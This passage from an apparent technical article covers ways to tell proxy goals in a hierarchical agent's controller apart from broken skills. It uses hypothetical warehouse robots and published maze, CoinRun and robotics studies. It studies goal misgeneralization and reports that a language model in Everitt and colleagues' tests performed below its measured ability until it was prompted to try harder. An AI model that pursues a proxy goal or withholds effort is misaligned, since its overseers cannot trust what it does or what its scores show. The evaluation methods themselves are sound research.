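The restriction also has to be in place from the start of training. An experimenter who masks the labels only for the test introduces a second shift and tests a different agent from the one in the warehouse. Some restrictions make the skills perform worse, since a walking skill that can't see the whole scene may bump into a forklift. So the experimenter still has to measure the skills after the shift, even when their inputs are narrow.

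An experimenter who needs a controller with a known proxy, to check that a diagnostic method works, could exaggerate the proxy in the controller's input and leave the skills' inputs alone. In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the cheese lies on a dish during training and apart from it in the test. In their main experiments, six grids of the observation show the dish's position and only one shows the cheese's. With a single grid for each, all the training methods were somewhat resistant to goal misgeneralization, even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies of the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish.

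### New conditions in which the goals agree

A low score after a shift may come from novelty itself, since new floor plans, lighting or labels could disrupt the agent in ways unrelated to its goal. A matched control addresses this by using episodes that are just as new but in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same choice.

For the warehouse, the experimenter builds several floor plans that are new to the robots. The printed dock is the nearest one in the control episodes and farther away in the distinguishing episodes. Robot A should deliver about 88.5% of its parcels in the control, as in training, because naming the nearest dock is again correct and its skills still work. With 100 control episodes, the observed rate will usually fall within about six points of that.

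The table adds a third robot, C. Its controller always names the printed dock, but its walk-to-dock skill works only 11.6% of the time on any unfamiliar floor plan. Robot B's walking skill is also assumed to fail because it tends to take the robot to the nearest dock, whichever dock the controller names.

| Robot | Fault | Correct when printed dock is nearest | Correct when printed dock is farther |
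|---|---|---|---|
| A | Controller usually names the nearest dock | 88.5% | 10.6% |
| B | Walking skill usually goes to the nearest dock | 88.5% | 10.6% |
| C | Walking skill fails on new floor plans | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The control identifies Robot C but doesn't distinguish A from B, because Robot B's skill also works when the named dock is the nearest. Distinguishing them requires calling the walking skill with a farther dock and seeing where the robot goes.

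The control should also match the distinguishing episodes in difficulty. A longer walk gives the agent more chances to fall over, so the experimenter can keep the printed dock 20 metres away in both kinds of episode. In the control, all the other docks are at least 30 metres away. In the distinguishing episode, one of them moves to 10 metres away, off the route to the printed dock. The label, the number of docks and the correct trip stay the same, and the only difference is which dock is nearest.

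Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a version of this check. They measured return on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree (non-distinguishing levels) and proxy reward on levels where they conflict (distinguishing levels). In the two cheese mazes, every training method earned a high return on the non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels, the proxy score was high where the intended score was low, which is evidence against a general breakdown in the agents' skills.

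The paper's non-distinguishing levels were new but came from the same generator as most of the training levels, while the distinguishing levels came from a different one. The two sets were therefore not equally novel, and one of the paper's results shows that this can matter. In the keys-and-chests maze, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did not reach the usual high return on levels with few keys and many chests. The two goals mostly agree on those levels, so a conflict between them is a poor explanation for the lower return. The reversed proportions themselves seem to have lowered it.

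### Keys, chests and moved coins

The keys-and-chests maze is an early example of a shift that changes priorities while the basic movements stay the same. Langosco and colleagues credit the idea to Barnett (2019). The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

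The experiment could not establish that the agent has sound skills and bad priorities, because the agent is one network with no skills that can be called and tested separately. An onlooker might still describe it that way, since walking through a maze and touching objects require much the same movements in both conditions.

Return is also an insensitive measure in this maze, because pursuing the proxy often delays the agent rather than making it fail. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Their discount factor is 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 50 steps late lowers its value by only about 5%. An agent that hoards keys but still opens all three chests before the 128-step limit may lose little return. They therefore also measured how many keys the agent was carrying, because more than three are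 useless when there are only three chests.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at getting the moved coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. But they counted deaths and stuck agents on the training levels, where the coin was usually in its old place, so the levels used for this control were also less novel than the test levels.

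An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by chance, so they also calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Agents that had never seen a moved coin in training still missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin did have some influence on them. The warehouse experiment needs the same kind of baseline. If the experimenter assigns labels at random among five docks, the printed dock will be the nearest for one parcel in five, and a controller that ignores labels will deliver 17.7% of parcels correctly.

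Making 2% of training levels distinguishing ones is not always enough to prevent misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents in the corner-cheese and keys-and-chests mazes misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up around 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Longer training helped a little in the dish maze. With a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but the gains diminished at lower shares, even when training continued to 1.5 billion steps.

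### Breaking a skill instead

The opposite shift damages a skill without changing the right choice. Suppose the experimenter wets the floor in front of every dock, while the dock on each label is still the nearest one. If the walk-to-dock skill now works on 50% of calls, correct deliveries fall to 0.97³ × 0.5, or about 45.6%, even though the controller chooses the right dock every time.

The experimenter must check that the right choice has stayed the same. If a parcel may go to either of two docks and only one has a wet floor, the other becomes the better choice, so a controller that switches docks may be responding sensibly to the danger. Labels that allow only one dock avoid this problem.

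Running both shifts on Robot A would give this pattern:

| Condition | Controller names the printed dock | Walk to the named dock succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled parcels | 12% | 97% |
| Wet floor | 100% | 50% |

Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a double dissociation. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined it in 1955 for patients with brain injuries. One patient does normally on task I and badly on task II, and a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, does the reverse. Teuber wanted both patients because the first alone may show only that task II is more vulnerable to damage. Shallice (1988) explained that if a single system serves two abilities, damage can remove the one that needs more of its capacity and spare the other.

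A hierarchical agent can have the same problem when both levels share a vision network. Reading a small label may need sharper vision than walking does, so a slight blur could ruin the choice of dock and leave the walk intact. The relabelling result alone might therefore reflect only the controller's harder visual task. The wet-floor result counts against this explanation because walking, supposedly the easier task, fails there while the choice of dock stays correct.

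*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of the general point. If both scores depend on a single underlying quantity, and neither falls when that quantity rises, then a change in either score shows which way the quantity moved. The choice score is higher with the wet floor than with the relabelled parcels, so the quantity must have risen, but the walking score is lower, so the quantity must also have fallen. This is a contradiction, so no single quantity of this kind can explain both scores.

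The proof assumes that a higher quantity gives a higher score, which may not hold for a controller that follows a proxy, such as choosing the nearest dock. Better vision would help this controller identify the nearest dock. In episodes where that dock is the wrong one, the controller would name the wrong dock more reliably, and its score on the intended goal would fall.

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger pattern called reversed association, and they discussed the subject again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). It requires one pair of conditions in which the two scores move together and another in which they move in opposite directions. Training and dim lighting could be the first pair, if dim lighting makes both choices and walks worse. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that this pattern can be used without knowing whether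 each score rises or falls with the underlying ability. If those directions are already known, an ordinary double dissociation is enough.

Reversed association assumes that each score changes in only one direction as a process increases. The choice score may violate this assumption, because better vision helps a proxy-following controller in the matched control and hurts it in distinguishing episodes. Reversed association also supports less than Dunn and Kirsner first claimed. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, agree that it can rule out a single process, but they give a counterexample in which the two processes are not independent. They let one score equal *p*₁ + *p*₂ and set *p*₂ = −*p*₁². The score then equals *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, even though *p*₁ completely determines *p*₂.

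Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports an inference to the best explanation but never a deduction. An engineer is in a better position to make that inference than a neuropsychologist, who has to assume that different patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries. The engineer can put one agent with fixed weights through both shifts, and knows where the boundary between controller and skills lies without inferring it from the failures.

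Even so, failures may not follow that boundary. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged systematically, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. In a robot, damage can spread from one level to the other within an episode. A robot that slips on the wet floor may drop its parcel and end up facing a wall, and its controller may then choose badly because it has never encountered that situation. That would lower the choice score even though the shift was meant to affect only walking. The experimenter should therefore score the controller's choices from states that a working skill could have produced, and count choices from other states separately.

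## Testing each skill on its own

Even when a shift is designed to leave the skills intact, only testing the skills can confirm that it did. In an isolated skill test, the experimenter puts the agent in a chosen state, calls one skill, lets it run until it stops, and scores the result against what the call asked for. They repeat this many times both under training conditions and after the shift, then compare the success rates. To test Robot B's walk-to-dock skill, they could put the robot in aisle 3 with a parcel in its gripper and call "walk to dock 4". The trial succeeds only if the robot stops at dock 4 within the time limit, so walking smoothly to dock 2 counts as a failure.

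Simulators suit this test because they can save the position and speed of every object and restore them exactly. With a physical robot, somebody has to set up each trial by hand.

### Choosing where the trials start

A skill may work well from some states and badly from others, so the starting states decide what a test can show. They can come from three sources:

- Training starts are states from which the skill began during training. They show whether the skill can still do what it learned to do.
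- Reached starts are states in which the agent's own controller called the skill after the shift. They show whether the skill worked for this controller.
- Correct-route starts are states in which a correct controller would have called the skill. They show whether the skill could have done its part in achieving the intended goal.

Two more warehouse robots show why the difference matters. Robot D's controller always names the printed dock. The robot learned its put-down skill at docks it approached from the front. On longer trips it arrives from the side, where the skill works only 11.6% of the time. Its other skills work 97% of the time, so Robot D also delivers 10.6% of its parcels correctly. Robot E has the same put-down skill, but its controller, like Robot A's, names the nearest dock for 88% of parcels.

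| Where the put-down trials start | Robot A | Robot D | Robot E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Reached starts | 97% | 11.6% | 86.8% |
| Correct-route starts | 97% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

Tests from training starts find nothing wrong with any of these robots. Tests from reached starts find Robot D's fault, but they make Robot E's skill look fairly healthy because its controller seldom takes it to a dock where the skill would fail. Even a perfect controller would raise Robot E's correct deliveries only from 1.3% to 10.6%, yet an investigator who ran only these two tests would probably blame the controller alone.

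Testing a skill from states the agent reached can also make a good skill look bad. If the controller calls "put down" when the parcel is already on the floor, the skill will fail because it shouldn't have been called. The experimenter should exclude states from which no version of the skill could succeed, and should write the exclusion rule before seeing the results so that it can't be tailored to excuse failures.

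To collect correct-route starts, the experimenter has to make the right choices for the agent and save the state each time a skill is called. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) used a similar procedure for training in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, where they taught a simulated robot arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training a skill, they ran it 500 times and saved the simulator's full state whenever it succeeded. They then trained the next skill from states drawn at random from those they had saved.

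### Skills that pass alone and fail in sequence

Robot D has what roboticists call a hand-off problem. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes this as one skill ending in a state that the next skill was not trained on or cannot solve. It credits the observation to *Habitat 2.0* (2021), which introduced a simulator and a set of household tasks for robots. The Habitat team trained individual skills to "reasonable degrees of success", then ran them in the order each task required. They plotted how many of 100 episodes were still on course after each pick, place, opening or closing. They also tried a perfect navigation skill, which removed one source of bad starting positions.

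Skills that score equally well on their own can perform very differently on the full task. *VER* (2022) compares two versions of the same household skills, one of which can also drive the robot's base. In both versions, the picking skill succeeded about 90% of the time on its own training task. On the full house-tidying task, success was 2% for the skills that couldn't drive and 32% for those that could. A picking skill that can drive can correct the robot's position when the navigation skill has stopped in the wrong place, but its training task gave no credit for this.

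*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same trained skills alone and in sequence in simulated homes. Each isolated trial started with the simulator restored to a moment when the skill began in a human demonstration. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated trials (87%), including 28 of 29 grasps. In the full tasks, each skill started wherever the previous one had finished. Across 30 attempts at ten tasks, the robot completed on average 19.5% of the reference sequence of skills. In one round of ten attempts, 100 of 232 skill calls (43%) succeeded.

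The 87% and the 43% are not strictly comparable because the two settings had different mixes of skills, and the robot often retried after a failure, which added calls in situations where it was already failing. Scoring errors are a less likely explanation for the gap. A vision-language model judged the calls, and two people reviewed a sample of those it had marked as failures without seeing its verdicts. They confirmed 20 of the 21 failures on which they could reach agreement.

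The failed calls suggest that the controller was not pursuing the wrong goal, although the isolated scores and near-zero task success alone could easily lead someone to conclude that it was. Of the 130 in that round, 58 were physical failures, such as a grasp that didn't hold. In 37 the robot didn't find the right object, and in 35 it stopped too far away for the next skill.

In the last group, a grasping skill hasn't failed if the can was out of reach when the controller called it. The navigation skill is at fault if its instructions were to stop within arm's reach. If the controller had information showing that the robot was too far away and called the grasp anyway, the controller is at fault.

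Rui and colleagues compared two rules for when the robot could move on from navigation. The looser rule required it only to reach the target's general area, while the stricter rule required the target to be within arm's reach. With the stricter rule, the robot made 99 navigation attempts instead of 74 and completed one of the ten tasks instead of none. The number of physical fumbles barely changed, from 61 to 58, so bad stopping places were only part of the problem.

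### Varying the command

Tests should vary the commands as well as the starting states. Otherwise, a skill like Robot B's, which tends to take the robot to the nearest dock whatever the command, could pass. A good test starts the robot repeatedly from the same spot and names a different dock each time.

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, ran a test of this kind on physical robots. Their system has a high-level policy that chooses subtasks and a low-level policy that moves the robot. For this test, they bypassed the high-level policy and gave the low-level policy the whole instruction. The robot faced matched arrangements of a makeup table, so only the instruction determined which object to take, which arm to use and where to put the object. They ran the same tasks with three other robot policies:

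| Low-level policy | Cotton pad | Eyelash curler | Makeup puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ0-VLA | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| π0.5 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| LingBot-VLA | 9/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

LingBot-VLA tended to pick up a nearby object instead of the one named in the instruction. A test with only the cotton pad would have shown a 90% success rate. If a skill in a hierarchical robot had the same habit, a controller that works correctly could appear to have the proxy goal of picking up the nearest object.

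We can learn little about distribution shift from these trials, because Cai and colleagues had fine-tuned τ0-VLA's low-level policy on demonstrations of each task. The trials also test memory, because a low-level policy that receives the whole instruction has to keep track of what it has done, which is normally the controller's job. This hardly matters in a task of two to four steps, but it mattered in a 22-step task of cooking tomatoes and eggs. The low-level policy succeeded in none of 10 trials with the whole instruction, and in 4 of 10 when the high-level policy gave it one subtask at a time. Adding salt barely changes the food's appearance, and policies working from the whole instruction tended to salt the dish repeatedly or not at all. Passing a test without task decomposition is therefore good evidence that the skills work, but a failure may only mean that the policy lost track of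 its progress.

Sometimes a skill fails because the command's wording is unfamiliar, even though the skill can perform the task. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose controller, a vision-language model, had to get a screw onto a plate. The controller sent the command "Grasp the screw", and the arm picked up a toy corn cob. The controller detected the mistake, commanded the arm to release the corn and repeated the original command. The arm picked up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom. The controller had chosen the right subtask every time, but the screw's name did not appear in the low-level policy's training data.

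Chen and colleagues also let the controller use other kinds of command, such as pointing to a position in the camera image or telling the arm which way to move. Average progress on the screw task rose from 30% to 80%. The low-level policy could evidently pick up a screw, so the main fault was at the interface, where the sentence didn't convey which object to take. The higher score comes from separate episodes, so it doesn't prove that a different command would have made the corn episode succeed.

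This is still a skill failure, but more practice at grasping would probably not help. The fix is to teach the policy the word or change the form of the command. An isolated test can reveal this kind of fault if the experimenter sends the same request in more than one form, such as "dock 4" and the dock's coordinates on a map.

### Predicting the whole task from its parts

Multiplying the isolated success rates predicts how a perfect controller would perform. For Robot A, the prediction is 88.5% but the result is 10.6%, so skill failure does not explain the shortfall of 77.9 percentage points. For Robot B, the result matches the prediction, so its one damaged skill accounts for the whole loss.

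Multiplying the success rates of skills tested alone predicted the full sequence's success fairly closely for Nouri and colleagues' robot arm. Reaching succeeded 97.8% of the time, grasping 94.0% and lifting 98.7%, which gives a predicted rate of 90.7%. The full sequence succeeded in 85.8% of 450 runs. By the definition of conditional probability, any sequence's success rate equals the product of its skills' rates when each rate counts only runs in which the earlier skills succeeded. Nouri and colleagues point out that their 85.8% fits this product, but the match is not evidence of good hand-offs. It is more useful to compare each skill's rate alone with its rate in the sequence. Grasping dropped by 2.8 percentage points and lifting by 0.2. Reaching dropped by 2.2 points even though no skill precedes it, so a gap of that size can arise without any hand-off problem.

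In the same paper, training scores would have been a poor predictor of one agent's performance. The agent moved through a grid of four rooms, using one skill to reach a spot within a room and another to cross a doorway. Each skill trained until it succeeded in 95% of recent episodes. A direct route to the farthest room takes five skill calls, so if each call succeeded independently 95% of the time, the agent would complete the route 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵). On new layouts, it reached the goal only 55.5% of the time. It followed plans the researchers had written by hand, so a learned proxy goal in the controller can't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the skill for moving within a room had trained in only one room.

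The product also assumes that failures are independent, but they often have a common cause. With a perfect controller, Robot A would deliver 97% of parcels if its four skills always failed in the same 3% of episodes, and 88% if no two ever failed in the same episode. Any other pattern of failures gives a result between these two, so correlation can't explain Robot A's 10.6%.

With weaker skills, correlation can be misleading. Suppose that half of all episodes take place in good light, where every skill works, and half in dim light, where each skill works 40% of the time. Each skill's overall rate is 70%, so the product of the four rates predicts a success rate of 24.0%. But a perfect controller would succeed in every well-lit episode and in 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of dim ones, for an average of 51.3%. A controller that made the wrong choice in half of its episodes, regardless of the light, would succeed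 in about 25.6%. Because this is close to the prediction, an investigator might blame the skills for all the failures. Calculating the product separately for each lighting condition and then averaging avoids this mistake.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a skill succeeds in all of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of such a run is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a conventional upper limit on the failure rate:

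*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a skill succeeds in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%. For *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The limit is much higher for short runs. τ0-VLA's 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In Rui and colleagues' isolated trials, the door-opening skill succeeded 7 times out of 7, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. They warn against reading much into the exact rates.

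Most skills also can't be expected to complete 60 trials without a failure. One that works 97% of the time has only a 16% chance of doing so. Two failures would be more typical, and the true failure rate could then plausibly be as high as about 10%.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the shortfall. For skill failures alone to bring Robot A down to 10.6%, at least one of its four skills would have to work no more than 57% of the time. Such a skill would succeed in ten straight trials less than 0.4% of the time, so ten clean trials per skill from correct-route starts are good evidence against that explanation. In a task with 20 calls, even 60 clean trials per skill may not be enough, because they don't rule out a failure rate of 4.9% per call, which would let a perfect controller finish only about 37% of its tasks.

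Twenty trials before the shift and twenty after it are too few to reliably detect a drop in a skill's success rate from 95% to 80%. If the true rates fell that much, success on a task with four such skills would fall from 81.5% to 41.0%. But suppose the skill succeeds in 19 of 20 trials before the shift and 16 of 20 after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives *p* = 0.34, which is far from significant. Experimenters sometimes conclude from a result like this that the skill is intact.

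To show that a skill is intact, the experimenter should choose the largest acceptable drop in success rate in advance, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. If the skill still works 97% of the time, about 145 trials per condition give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a skill that has dropped by that much. Ruling out a drop of 2 points takes about 900 trials per condition.

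### From a shortfall to a lack of goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues use the same logic in their goal-directedness score for language models. In one task, the model takes noisy measurements of some blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. To test measurement on its own, the researchers first have the model estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate the full task 10,000 times. Each simulation adds a recorded error to each block's true height and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average true height of these simulated towers is the prediction for the model's own towers, and the researchers interpret a lower actual average as a lack of goal-directedness.

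Robot D shows how this inference can fail. Measuring its four skills from training starts gives a predicted correct-delivery rate of 88.5%, or 17.7% if the controller chose at random among the five docks. Robot D actually makes 10.6% of its deliveries correctly, so its score is (10.6 − 17.7) / (88.5 − 17.7), or about −0.10. Robot A gets the same score, but Robot D's controller chooses the right dock every time. Measuring the put-down skill from correct-route starts instead lowers the prediction to 10.6% and raises Robot D's score to 1.

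A language model's equivalent of the starting state is the text it has already read and written. A model that measures a block well in a short, simple task may measure it less well in the middle of a complicated one. Everitt and colleagues tested this and found that the longer text did not explain the shortfall. They also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could build a chosen arrangement as well within a larger task as on its own, so combining tasks does not always reduce performance. The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones. If a model already performs below its ability in the separate height test, the prediction will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high.

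The drop in the number of measurements during larger tasks is better evidence than the score, because the models were free to take more. Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The model itself was the same, so at least some of the original shortfall came from ability it wasn't using. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the prediction. The rest of the gap could be a lack of effort that the prompt didn't fix, or the separate height test may have overstated how well the model can measure during a larger task.

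## Replacing the controller with one known to be right

Multiplying isolated success rates predicts how an agent would do if its controller always chose correctly. An experimenter can measure this directly by keeping the learned skills, letting an oracle make every choice, and rerunning the whole task. The oracle can be a person, a script or a planner that reads the simulator's state. The robot then follows a correct route, and each skill starts where the previous one left it, so the result includes hand-off problems and correlated failures that the multiplication can miss.

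The comparison is fair only if nothing but the choices changes. The experimenter freezes the skills' weights, gives both controllers the same starting states and time limit, and sends the oracle's choices through the same interface. If *S*_own is the success rate with the agent's own controller and *S*_oracle is the rate with the oracle, the usual accounting is:

- loss charged to the controller = *S*_oracle − *S*_own
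- loss charged to the skills = 1 − *S*_oracle

For three of the warehouse robots, with an oracle that always names the printed dock, this gives:

| After the shift | Robot A | Robot B | Robot D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deliveries, own controller | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Correct deliveries, oracle | 88.5% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Charged to the controller | 77.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Charged to the skills | 11.5 points | 89.4 points | 89.4 points |

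Robot D's put-down skill fails when the robot approaches a dock from the side. Testing the skill from its training start states did not reveal this fault, but swapping in the oracle controller does, because the oracle's choices lead the robot to approach from the side.

A gap as large as Robot A's doesn't take many trials to detect. If Robot A delivers 1 of 10 parcels with its own controller and 9 of 10 with the oracle, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.001.

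The rise to 88.5% supports the first three of the four claims needed to blame the controller. It does not test the fourth, that the controller's choices fit a proxy goal, because replacing a confused controller with an oracle would produce much the same rise.

### Directions through a maze

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the controller in eight simulated maze tasks. Their agent had learned both levels from recorded movements. Its controller proposes a nearby state on the way to the goal, and a low-level policy moves there. With its own controller, the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the tasks. When the researchers kept the low-level policy but had an oracle supply the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path, success rose to around 90%.

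They traced the fault to the value function that both levels had learned from, which estimates how good each state is for reaching a given goal. Its estimates were accurate close to the goal, which was enough for the low-level policy because its subgoals are always close. For distant goals, it often ranked states in the wrong order, so the controller's training favoured some subgoals that led away from the goal.

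Simple arithmetic suggests why distant goals are harder. The agent receives −1 for each step until it arrives, and a discount factor *γ* shrinks later rewards, so the correct value of a state *d* steps from the goal is

*V* = −(1 − *γ*^*d*) / (1 − *γ*).

With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99, moving from 50 steps away from the goal to 25 raises the value by 17.3. Moving from 1,000 steps away to 975 raises it by only 0.0012, so a tiny estimation error can make the farther state's value appear higher. Ahn and colleagues shortened the effective distance by training a new value function for the controller over blocks of several steps, and the resulting controllers did well on long tasks.

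This agent shows the same pattern as Robot A but no sign of a proxy goal. Its controller received the correct destination but gave bad directions for reaching it.

### A robot that follows pointing and gaze

In *EDITH*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a person as the oracle. Their robot, also called EDITH, takes requests such as "give me this muffin" from someone wearing smart glasses, which record speech, a first-person view and where the wearer is looking. The controller, a vision-language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), turns the recording into a list of subtasks. Each subtask has an instruction and a keyframe, the video frame in which the person's gaze or gesture shows most clearly what they want. A low-level policy fine-tuned from π0.5 then carries out the subtasks in order.

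The robot had three tasks:

- serve three muffins from a display of six as the person points to each one;
- put two of five tumblers into different baskets, again following the person's pointing;
- hand over a screwdriver and later a metal part while the person assembles a stand, using gaze to tell which ones they want.

In the main experiment, four people each ran 12 trials per task, with arrangements and requests that were new to the robot. EDITH completed every subtask in 48.6% of trials and finished 75.9% of subtasks on average.

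To find the source of the failures, the researchers had a human supply the correct instructions and keyframes in place of the vision-language model. They attributed the gap between EDITH and this oracle to the controller, and the gap between the oracle and 100% to the low-level policy. The main source of failure varied between tasks, but the controller accounted for the larger share on average. If EDITH did about as well in this analysis as in the main experiment, the controller caused more than half of its 51.4-point shortfall from 100%, and the robot must have succeeded more than 74% of the time with the human's instructions and keyframes.

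The evidence for any single task is weak because only two evaluators took part in this analysis. If each ran 12 trials per task, as in the main experiment, each oracle success rate comes from 24 trials. Eighteen successes in 24 would be compatible with a true rate of about 53% to 90%. The choice of evaluators may also matter. The low-level policy sometimes failed when a keyframe showed a field of view unlike those in its training data, and two of the four people in the main experiment had helped collect that data. If those two were the evaluators here, the skills probably looked better than they would have with people who hadn't helped collect the data.

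Most of the controller's errors were keyframes taken slightly too early or too late, especially when people made requests in quick succession. If the person's finger has already moved on, a late keyframe sends the robot to the wrong muffin. Bad timing explains such a mistake without any proxy goal. A controller with a proxy goal such as "serve the nearest muffin" would keep choosing the same position in the display, whereas mistimed keyframes should produce errors that follow the order of the person's gestures.

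### Subgoals that look good only to the planner

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) studied a controller that made its agent perform worse. They started from LeWorldModel, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and predicts how each action will change that vector. To reach a goal image, LeWorldModel samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted final vectors are closest to the goal's vector, and samples again around them. They call this a flat planner because it has only one level.

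The researchers left LeWorldModel's weights unchanged and added a controller, calling the combination Hi-LeWM. The controller plans in macro-actions, vectors that each represent a chunk of small actions. It searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal, then passes the first predicted intermediate state to LeWorldModel's planner as a subgoal. That planner serves as the skill, since it tries to reach each subgoal the controller sets.

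Their main test was PushT, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They took the starting state and the goal, 50 steps apart, from the same expert demonstration. The oracle's subgoals were the real intermediate states from that demonstration.

| Source of the subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (flat planner) | 52.7% |
| Learned controller | 38.7% |
| Oracle | 73.3% |
| Learned controller, search kept near familiar macro-actions | 48.7% |
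| The same, with staged execution | 64.0% |

The success rates are averages over three random seeds, with 50 episodes per run, and the planners' rates come from the best setting in a sweep. The usual method of dividing the errors attributes 34.6 points of the failure rate to the controller and 26.7 to the lower level. Each success rate is based on about 150 episodes, which gives a sampling error of around 4 points, so chance can't explain the oracle's advantage. The ten-point gain from keeping the search near familiar macro-actions is less certain.

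To see what was wrong with the subgoals, the researchers compared the controller's two-stage forecasts with what happened in the demonstrations. They first gave the forecasting model the demonstration's own macro-actions and had it forecast the second stage both from its own first prediction and from the true state. They then gave it the macro-actions that the controller's search had chosen. The numbers are mean squared errors.

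| Macro-actions | Error at first stage | Error at second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration's, corrected after first stage | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Demonstration's, uncorrected | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With the demonstration's macro-actions, the forecasts get worse from the first stage to the second, as expected when errors accumulate. With the macro-actions the search chose, the second-stage error is about 20 times smaller than in the uncorrected forecast. The search is probably exploiting the model's mistakes, because its sequence gets a much better forecast than the macro-actions that actually produced the outcome.

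The search can do this because it scores only the predicted final state. It can pick macro-actions unlike any in training, for which the forecasts may be badly wrong. Nothing penalises an unrealistic intermediate state, even though that state is the subgoal the lower level has to reach.

The first-stage error of 0.347 would not prove this on its own, because the search might have found a different but equally good route. The researchers also trained a decoder to turn latent vectors back into images. It produced clear images from forecasts based on real macro-actions, but the search's subgoals came out blurred and didn't match positions the agent could reach.

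Their repair changed only the controller. They built a bank of macro-action sequences from the training data and kept the search close to them, which raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%. Adding staged execution, in which the controller plans once at the start and works through its subgoals on a fixed schedule, raised success to 64.0%. The two changes depended on each other in part of the sweep. With one two-stage plan, success was 35.3% with neither change, 34.7% with only the restricted search, 42.0% with only staged execution, and 64.0% with both.

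None of this shows that the controller had the wrong goal. The search always had the correct goal image and minimised the predicted distance to it. Restricting the search and changing its schedule recovered most of the loss without changing that objective. A controller that sought a different outcome would need a different repair, so this is evidence against the objection that the controller's real goal was a low *predicted* distance, which is a proxy for arriving. The experiment also had no distinguishing episodes, so it couldn't have revealed a proxy goal even if there had been one.

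### When the oracle misleads

An oracle may have information that no controller could have. Caselli and colleagues' oracle takes its subgoals from a recording of a successful attempt, and the human in Lee and colleagues' analysis supplied keyframes known to be correct. If a person points vaguely between two muffins, even an ideal controller would sometimes guess wrong, but this method attributes those failures to the controller. Similarly, a warehouse oracle that uses the order database will do better than any controller that has to read smudged labels. A fairer oracle would be a person who sees only what the controller sees.

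An oracle can also hide weak skills by working around them. Suppose a human takes over from Robot D's controller and notices that parcels fall when the robot approaches a dock from the side. The human starts sending the robot past the dock first, so that it arrives from the front, and correct deliveries rise to 88.5%. The accounting now counts 77.9 points as controller error, even though the controller had named the right dock every time.

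Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much their low-level policy could do with the best possible commands, so they let a human oracle use every kind of command the policy had learned. The oracle succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The human had to wait at least two seconds between commands, partly to prevent them from steering the arm continuously. Success was lower when the human could use only one kind of command at a time, and lowest with ordinary task descriptions. The same person using the same low-level skills therefore got different scores depending on which commands were available. An oracle used to judge a particular controller should have only the commands that controller can send.

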